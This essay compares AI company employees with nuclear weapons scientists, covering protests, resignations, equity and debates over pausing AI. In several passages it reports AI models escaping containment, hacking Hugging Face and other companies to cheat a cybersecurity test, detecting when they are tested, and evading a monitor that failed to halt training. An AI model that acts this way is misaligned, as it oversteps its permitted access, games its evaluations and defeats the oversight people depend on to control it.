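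Employees have been much readier to answer a colleague than to answer protesters. When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that people there did believe, as Coxon had said, that AI could kill everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), so his estimate concerned future models.

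Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, recommended Coxon's posts. Speaking for himself and not the company, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried.

Coxon had trained models at both companies, so his former colleagues could hardly call him uninformed, which is what young physicists at Livermore had called most of their critics. But Reichstadter had made many of the same points from his folding chair a year earlier. He based his case partly on what insiders had said, telling the Standard that Amodei acknowledged the risk to his children's lives.

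The executives' replies were nearly as agreeable. Amodei said he was far more on Coxon's side than against him, but he also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

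Anthropic as a company said less. After two weeks, it had not publicly responded to Reichstadter. Its website says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its share sale documents warn that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pho called the danger part of the selling point. Companies selling shares must disclose their risks, so Pho's remark may be unfair, and the warning is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

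At Livermore, Jack Kahn told reporters that the laboratory and the protesters shared a goal but differed over how to reach it. Many AI employees agree with protesters about the goal and also about part of the method. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. No petition of that size is known from the staff of the weapons laboratories, and their senior managers would have been very unlikely to sign one.

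The significance of the signatures is debatable. Marks, who signed, said many staff "desperately want to slow down". But the statement only asks for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so someone who opposed a pause this year could have signed it. Signing alongside the chief executive also took much less courage than Hugh DeWitt needed to criticise Livermore.

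Some Google DeepMind employees have become protesters themselves, over a different issue, the company's military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported in May that their campaign includes demonstrations and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as the Gemini assistant. By December about 1,200 employees in London were preparing to vote on a union. Two organisers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza. They want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

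These organisers worry about what customers do with AI, and they might not object to building a more powerful model. They resemble the weapons scientist who told Gusterson he could never work on conventional weapons, because armies use them.

### Careful people at the frontier

The fullest defence of working at an AI company comes from Joe Carlsmith, who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, mostly studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in this, and that everyone who worked there should face that possibility.

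Carlsmith wrote this before his first day, so it records his reasons before the company could change them. Nobody has a similar record for the weapons designers, who told interviewers years later why they had joined. But his career was unusual, and he believed he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee. Most of the employees who write at length about the morality of their work are safety researchers, and most are at Anthropic. Engineers who joined Anthropic or OpenAI for the salary and the interesting problems, as many physicists joined Livermore, have less reason to publish essays about it. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

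Carlsmith's main argument was that a careful company at the frontier can do things that outsiders cannot: study the most advanced models and share the results, show other companies good practice, and support regulation with some authority. He judged that this probably outweighed the harm Anthropic did by speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but added that a fair comparison would have to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

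Critics reply that competition limits how careful even a safety-minded company can be. In a 2024 forum discussion, *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a commenter argued that safety-conscious people almost always have to make the same decisions as everyone else to stay in front. In a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, the AI pioneer said that companies led by people of goodwill would disappear if they did not do what their rivals did, and that the only solution was rules for all of them.

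The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules about the safeguards that more capable models need. A critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company of quietly weakening these rules, for example by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. Carlsmith had not looked into the changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable. But he agreed that they showed the limits of voluntary promises, and he was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on it making crippling commercial sacrifices. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would force it to cut corners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

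A modest change in assumptions can undo the argument, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company builds superintelligence first, and 20 per cent if a careless rival does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence lowers the overall risk from 20 to about 17 per cent. Now suppose that an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises both risks by a fifth, to 12 and 24 per cent. The overall risk is then 20 per cent again (one-third of 12 plus two-thirds of 24), so the careful company's presence has not reduced it. Nobody can measure these quantities, so well-informed people can easily disagree about whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

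Most of the weapons scientists Gusterson met made a similar argument, trusting Western countries with the bomb but not countries like Iran. But they were vouching for a government, whereas Anthropic's employees are vouching for their own employer over companies that many of them could have joined or used to work for.

### Someone else would build it

Marks writes that developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead and either abuse the technology or build it less safely. Carlsmith writes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do so anyway, but he warns that people could use this as an excuse when they really want to be involved.

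Every AI company can argue that its competitors would continue if it stopped. If five companies each continue for that reason, each is right about the others, but together they create the race they all use as their justification. Coxon urged researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. At Anthropic, he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Carlsmith responded that some competitors intended to continue whatever anyone else did, so a company that stopped to set an example would not stop them.

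Trazzi designed his demand for people who reason this way. Employees who work on AI only because others would build it have no obvious reason to oppose a halt that binds everyone. *You should come to the AI protest* likewise invited people to a march for a "conditional pause". The demand's weakness is that a company can promise to stop if all its rivals do, then continue as before. The company loses nothing by promising this unless governments make the rivals agree.

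Some employees and protesters largely agree that everyone should halt. Carlsmith supports preventing anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to make it safe. He does not think Anthropic should shut down alone in the meantime, though he thinks it may reach a point where it should drop out of the race. Reichstadter and Callender want Anthropic to stop now.

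Gorbachev's suspension of Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 was something like a unilateral pause, but American tests continued. An AI employee could fairly cite this as evidence that rivals don't stop just because one side does. A protester could answer that the suspension added to the pressure that eventually ended American testing.

Competition among the AI companies would be easier to restrain than the nuclear arms race was, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American and Congress could slow all three at once. No American law could bind Livermore's rival, the Soviet Union. Slowing the American AI companies would still leave competition from China, but it would remove the pressure from the competitors these employees mention most.

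### Access to the strongest models

Marks says he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. Carlsmith had written about frontier model development from a distance for years, and wanted to see for himself how a company does it and work with the people most likely to put safety methods into practice. Neither could easily do this from outside a company. A company can let outsiders test its models, but it decides which ones and when.

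Executives have used a more ambitious version of the argument to defend building stronger models. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI. He also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules to slow it. Explaining the case for more powerful AI, Marks said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably make them do what people intend, which is known as alignment. So far as there is a plan, it is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to train its successors better than people could.

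Bengio thinks it is absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). He proposes a different kind of system, which critics say may arrive too late to matter. Carlsmith, who shares much of Bengio's alarm, describes the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us, and calls it nowhere near good enough.

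Access to the strongest models is a better reason for a researcher to join an AI company than for the company to build its next model. A researcher can learn a great deal from the strongest model that already exists. Access is a reason to build a stronger one only if rivals are about to do so anyway, or if researchers can't find the problems that matter by studying today's models.

The weapons laboratories had similarly said that they could not do without nuclear tests, but their designers learned to manage without them. That is a reason to be sceptical when experts say that work they enjoy is indispensable. But the weapons designers had a stock of warheads whose designs had already worked in tests in Nevada, while AI researchers have no proven design for a safe superintelligence.

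### The benefits

Employees who defend their work against the charge of risking extinction say little about its benefits. Carlsmith takes the medical and economic gains seriously but doesn't think they justify the present risk. He suggests that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned to build superintelligence more safely. But he believes humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something like it, to achieve anything near its full potential.

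Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that usefulness and safety go together, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. When these models fail to do so, the consequences can be worse. Other employees, especially those who deal with customers, may well think about the benefits more than Carlsmith does, but they rarely take part in these debates.

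More than a billion people use AI, so an AI company employee can meet someone their work has helped. Nuclear weapons designers couldn't, because they claimed to have prevented a world war, and nobody could identify a person who was alive because of a particular warhead. But the usefulness of today's AI models is poor evidence about how dangerous later ones will be.

### A product that people use

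The most important belief in the weapons laboratories was that nobody would ever use the weapons. AI employees cannot believe this about their models, because their companies exist to sell them. The models have also done harm that nobody asked for. Marks pointed out that in 2026, models from more than one developer hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

Testing seems to have made nuclear weapons designers more confident and AI company employees less so. Gusterson thought that designers gained confidence each time an explosion matched their predictions. Coxon described models that can detect when they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A good result is much less reassuring if a model can behave well because it has detected the test, which a bomb could not do. This may be partly why worry increases with seniority at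 AI companies, if Marks is right, whereas senior designers at Los Alamos had proved themselves in tests and trusted the results.

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The weapons scientists sounded calmer, but they may have been living with similar odds, since the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War does not rule out a yearly risk at that level. Paul Brown was closer to Hubinger than most of the other designers were because he accepted that deterrence involved some risk, though he did not put a number on it.

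Hubinger and Marks describe the danger in plain words and keep doing their jobs, which is some evidence against the theory that people can do such work only by repressing their fear. But expressing the danger as a percentage could itself be a way of keeping fear at a distance, much as Carol Cohn found that nuclear strategists' jargon was. Carlsmith's essay is more emotional. He wrote that part of him was excited by the new job and another part felt heavier, because this was "not a game humanity is ready to play".

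### Secrecy, government and shares

AI companies keep secrets, but an employee who reveals a doubt does not risk losing a government clearance. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure. He also criticised Anthropic for having used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned.

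Hubinger and Marks could therefore say things that would have caused a weapons scientist years of trouble. James Doyle lost his job at Los Alamos after he published an article calling deterrence a myth, though officials denied that the article was the reason. AI company employees' freedom to speak has limits and probably varies between companies. The DeepMind organisers, who were challenging their employer's contracts, would speak to reporters only anonymously. Challenging those contracts was riskier than agreeing with the chief executive about the danger of extinction.

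Outsiders can also learn more about AI models than they could about nuclear weapons. Anyone can use Claude or ChatGPT and see some of its faults, whereas members of the Livermore Action Group had no way to test a warhead. But AI companies keep their newest models internal for a time. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Protesters who worry about that model have to rely on what insiders choose to tell them.

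Weapons scientists could truthfully say that an elected government had asked for the bombs and would decide whether to use them, though DeWitt noticed that leaving such questions to Washington was also convenient for his colleagues. For now, AI researchers have a weaker answer when asked who approved the risk, because they work for private companies that chose to build this technology. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to take on some of the responsibility that weapons scientists could always assign to it.

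Money separates the two groups further. The weapons laboratories offered good salaries and generous pensions, but a designer did not own part of Livermore. AI employees often receive equity, shares in the company that become theirs after a set period. On the day of the November protest, Anthropic's stock market debut turned some of them into millionaires on paper. Its seven cofounders had about $200 billion to split between them, according to an October headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* archive. A pause could cost these people a fortune, whereas a test ban cost designers mainly their favourite experiment. (Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares were his, as he pointed out to Axios.)

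A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked why he was willing to take equity when his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith had promised in the essay to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, but he admitted that some risk of bias remained.

An Anthropic employee then said that owning shares in the company hardly affected their decisions. The employee had pledged half the shares to charity and could not remember ever thinking about the share price when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded that money pledged to good causes is still a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and that colleagues had pledged far more money. A weapons designer at Livermore could believe that his work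 kept the peace, but he did not also expect it to fund a large part of the charity he cared about.

The employee thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more than owning shares does, and guessed that the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as the shares. This seems to fit Gusterson's experience, since his nightmares stopped in Livermore.

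## Resignations from AI companies compared with departures from the weapons laboratories

Some AI researchers who were as worried as Hubinger and Marks resigned. The best known is Jacob Coxon. Before him, most of the prominent people who quit AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety. Coxon had helped make the models more powerful, so his position was closer to a bomb designer's.

### Two departures from Anthropic

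Coxon, who was 27 and had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He resigned on 8 September 2026. In a Time magazine interview that appears in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him resign. He had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control.

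He saw the speed of AI progress most clearly in mathematics, where AI had begun to solve famous problems, and he feared that AI research would accelerate in the same way. He was struck by the lack of control when OpenAI's models broke out of the system meant to contain them and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. He said he "definitely" regretted his part in the technology, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

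Coxon objected to the race itself and wanted the leading companies at least to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement. The closest case at Livermore is Andreas Toupadakis, who also rejected the work as a whole. But Toupadakis said the laboratory had misled him about the job, while Coxon knew what he was joining. Coxon did accuse executives and senior researchers of toning down in public the fears they expressed in private. Roy Woodruff made nearly the opposite complaint, that his colleagues were telling the government the X-ray laser worked better than it did.

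Neither company immediately answered Time's request for comment. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei and Hubinger later gave largely sympathetic replies, and that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Livermore's spokesmen, by contrast, had disputed Isaac Trotts's account of the B61 bomb in detail. An employer may withstand criticism better by agreeing with it than by denying it, because a critic can try to disprove a denial but has little left to prove when his former employer says he is right and continues the work.

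Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a win. But he doubted politicians would act while outsiders could not see what the companies were building, and companies that agreed to hold back might be breaking antitrust law.

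Neither man named protesters among his reasons for leaving. Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, so he must have joined after Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike and the March 2026 rally, both held outside its offices. If he knew about them, they didn't stop him from taking the job. He stood with the demonstrators in November, two months after resigning.

### David Robinson and the safety reports

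David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports, which describe a new model's risks, for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson's main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because nobody can foresee every problem with a new model, and a small failure can teach developers how to prevent a larger one. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error. But he argued that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's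 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. If so, trial and error stops being safe once a single failure is too big to recover from.

华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack but that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup that those industries use to keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wanted researchers to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds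 much stronger ones. He concluded that the pressure for such changes would have to come from outside, because OpenAI's staff were too busy rushing to consider them.

OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't address his criticism of strengthening safeguards after each failure.

Robinson's closest counterpart at Livermore is probably David Lappa, who refused to sign a report on plutonium violations. Both objected to how an organisation handled something dangerous, but neither is known to have thought that nobody should make it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing the people he had worked with as smart and hard-working.

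Published accounts of the essay do not mention protesters as an influence. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers a couple of days earlier for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but Bot Mutiny found no reported connection to Robinson's departure.

### Earlier departures

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who had led a safety team with him, left the same month, and the company disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AI with human-like general abilities but was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish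 research about the risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raised such concerns. None of these people is known to have credited protesters with influencing them.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Like Peter Hagelstein at Livermore, he gave no clear reason for leaving, so it is unclear whether protest played a part, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*, Anthropic said it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

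### Whether to leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Companies say China must not win the race, and each American company says only it will behave morally. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no country or company is ready to safely build the systems they are racing to build. He also expects regulation to come too late. He loved the work and wanted to continue, so for years he had told himself that catastrophe was a remote problem somebody else would solve.

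Bengio admits that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. He asks readers to help organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was recruiting, which is a reason to read the appeal with some care, but he could also offer people who left somewhere to work, unlike the pope, who had asked weapons scientists to leave their laboratories without offering them jobs.

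No employee seems to have published a direct reply to Bengio, but several people had already described why researchers stayed. Benton wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they risked taking part in enormous harm if they continued. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed with him about the danger. He told Time that they had accepted the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful when he joined Anthropic, because he expected a careful company to influence the rest of the industry.

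Bengio's argument is stronger for pretraining researchers than for safety researchers. A company that loses a pretraining researcher loses someone who was making its models more powerful, and finding a replacement takes time. Losing a safety researcher may not delay the next model at all, and fewer people would be left to check it. Bengio was appealing to people who prioritise safety, many of whom work on safety teams. Their departure would do little to slow the race unless their work also helps the companies to release models, which it may well do. A thorough safety report can reassure customers and governments, and Robinson had overseen a dozen safety reports for a company whose culture he came to think was broken. Woodruff gave up his post at Livermore partly because he believed that staying would lend his credibility to other people's claims.

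Researchers who leave one AI company can also strengthen another. The researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and said they wanted to put safety first. Their company became a strong competitor to OpenAI, and Leike joined it in 2024. A physicist who fell out with Livermore could move to Los Alamos, as Woodruff did, but could hardly start a third laboratory to design warheads.

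Livermore's internal critics rarely persuaded their managers. Hugh DeWitt criticised the laboratory for two decades and seems to have changed no senior manager's mind. Woodruff could not get his corrections sent even though he ran the weapons programme. Ray Kidder had more success, but with an energy secretary who wanted to hear the case against nuclear testing. Toupadakis and Trotts won publicity by resigning, but neither is known to have changed what Livermore did.

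This history suggests that a critic who stays is most useful when someone with power over the institution wants a second opinion. The energy secretary could make the laboratory directors defend their case because the government owned the laboratories and paid for the work. No American official has that kind of authority over Anthropic or OpenAI, so employees who stay there as critics are in a weaker position.

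An AI researcher who leaves may lose influence faster than a weapons designer did. The warheads that Kidder understood stayed in the arsenal for decades, while Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's models could be out of date within a year. Benton's choice of METR is a compromise between staying and leaving, since METR studies the companies' systems from outside. However, an outside evaluator usually needs a company's cooperation to see its newest models.

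Employees who stayed can point to one modest result. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to the concern employees expressed in their July statement. The incidents would have put pressure on the companies even without the statement. OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model on 28 August, so the pause did not mean it had stopped competing to build more powerful AI.

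### What it costs to go

An AI researcher has more job options than a weapons scientist did. Secret work left gaps in a weapons scientist's résumé, and Toupadakis ended up teaching part-time. Coxon moved between two leading AI companies within a year and then hoped to write about what the future might look like, inspired by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo started. Still, the employers who pay most for Coxon's skills are presumably other AI companies, so a researcher who objects to the whole AI race has fewer options than one who dislikes a particular manager.

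AI researchers also face lighter penalties for talking. A weapons scientist who revealed nuclear secrets, even after leaving the job, could go to prison. AI researchers mostly owe secrecy under contracts, which a company can waive, though the terms can still be harsh. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarises a Vox investigation into OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox's report.

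Companies can also dismiss people for breaking confidentiality, as OpenAI did with the three safety researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a dismissal is meant to protect a secret or punish a critic, and the same is true of James Doyle's dismissal from Los Alamos.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not posts on social media. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, probably would not have.

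The law would also have been a poor fit for Coxon's complaint, because he was warning about where the industry was heading and could have described all of it without revealing a violation. The signatories of the 2024 letter had argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve any. Legal protection also may not make a job bearable. Lappa resigned even after winning a ruling that Livermore had retaliated against him.

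Shares complicate the decision to resign in a way that Livermore's pensions did not. Axios reported that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left two months short of that. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry he was warning about. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), giving up the Anthropic shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the company.

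Unsold shares are a reason to stay, but selling them can make it easier to leave. An employee who has sold enough stock can afford to be out of work for years, while few physicists on a laboratory salary could. Anthropic's stock market debut in November may therefore lead some employees with doubts to stay until they can sell their shares and then leave. If resignations rise once employees can sell, the cause could be money rather than growing alarm.

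The resignations differed most in how much attention they received. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Robinson's essay led to an interview with Ezra Klein, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) noted. By contrast, Toupadakis had an open letter and the help of a few activist groups.

Timing and support from colleagues helped Coxon's resignation get attention. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one of the things that set it apart. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Coxon also resigned from a company that had made responsible development part of its identity, during an election campaign in which AI was a central issue. Some of the attention was hostile. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his warning "sanctimonious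 doomer posting".

### Counting the doubters

Benton, Coxon and Robinson all left within about five weeks. That is nearly as many as are known to have left Livermore over moral objections in the two decades after the first mass blockades. AI researchers can find other work more easily than weapons scientists, face lighter penalties for speaking, and can reach millions of readers without a peace group to organise a press conference, so the comparison doesn't mean that they have more doubts or stronger consciences.

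As with Livermore, the number of public resignations can't be used to work out what share of staff have doubts, because the AI companies have not published how many people leave and why. In the week of Sharma's letter, two cofounders of another AI company, xAI, quit within 24 hours of each other, and a count of conscientious resignations could wrongly include or exclude them. Benton had intended to explain his departure later, but Coxon's post prompted him to write his essay when he did. Without it, he might have been missing from the count for months.

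Many concerned people have also stayed. In 2026, 1,324 employees signed the July statement, while only four of the people discussed here, including Sharma, left with a public warning. If one in ten signatories seriously doubted whether they should be doing their jobs, about 130 doubters would still be at work, or more than 30 for each person who left. The real proportion could be far lower or higher, and some doubters may not have signed.

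Even a complete list of resignations and reasons would measure willingness to leave, which depends on savings, family and whether a person thinks leaving will help. Hubinger, who was Benton's manager at Anthropic, stayed when Benton left, although both believe that AI could kill everyone. Benton says Hubinger's estimate of that risk is sincere.
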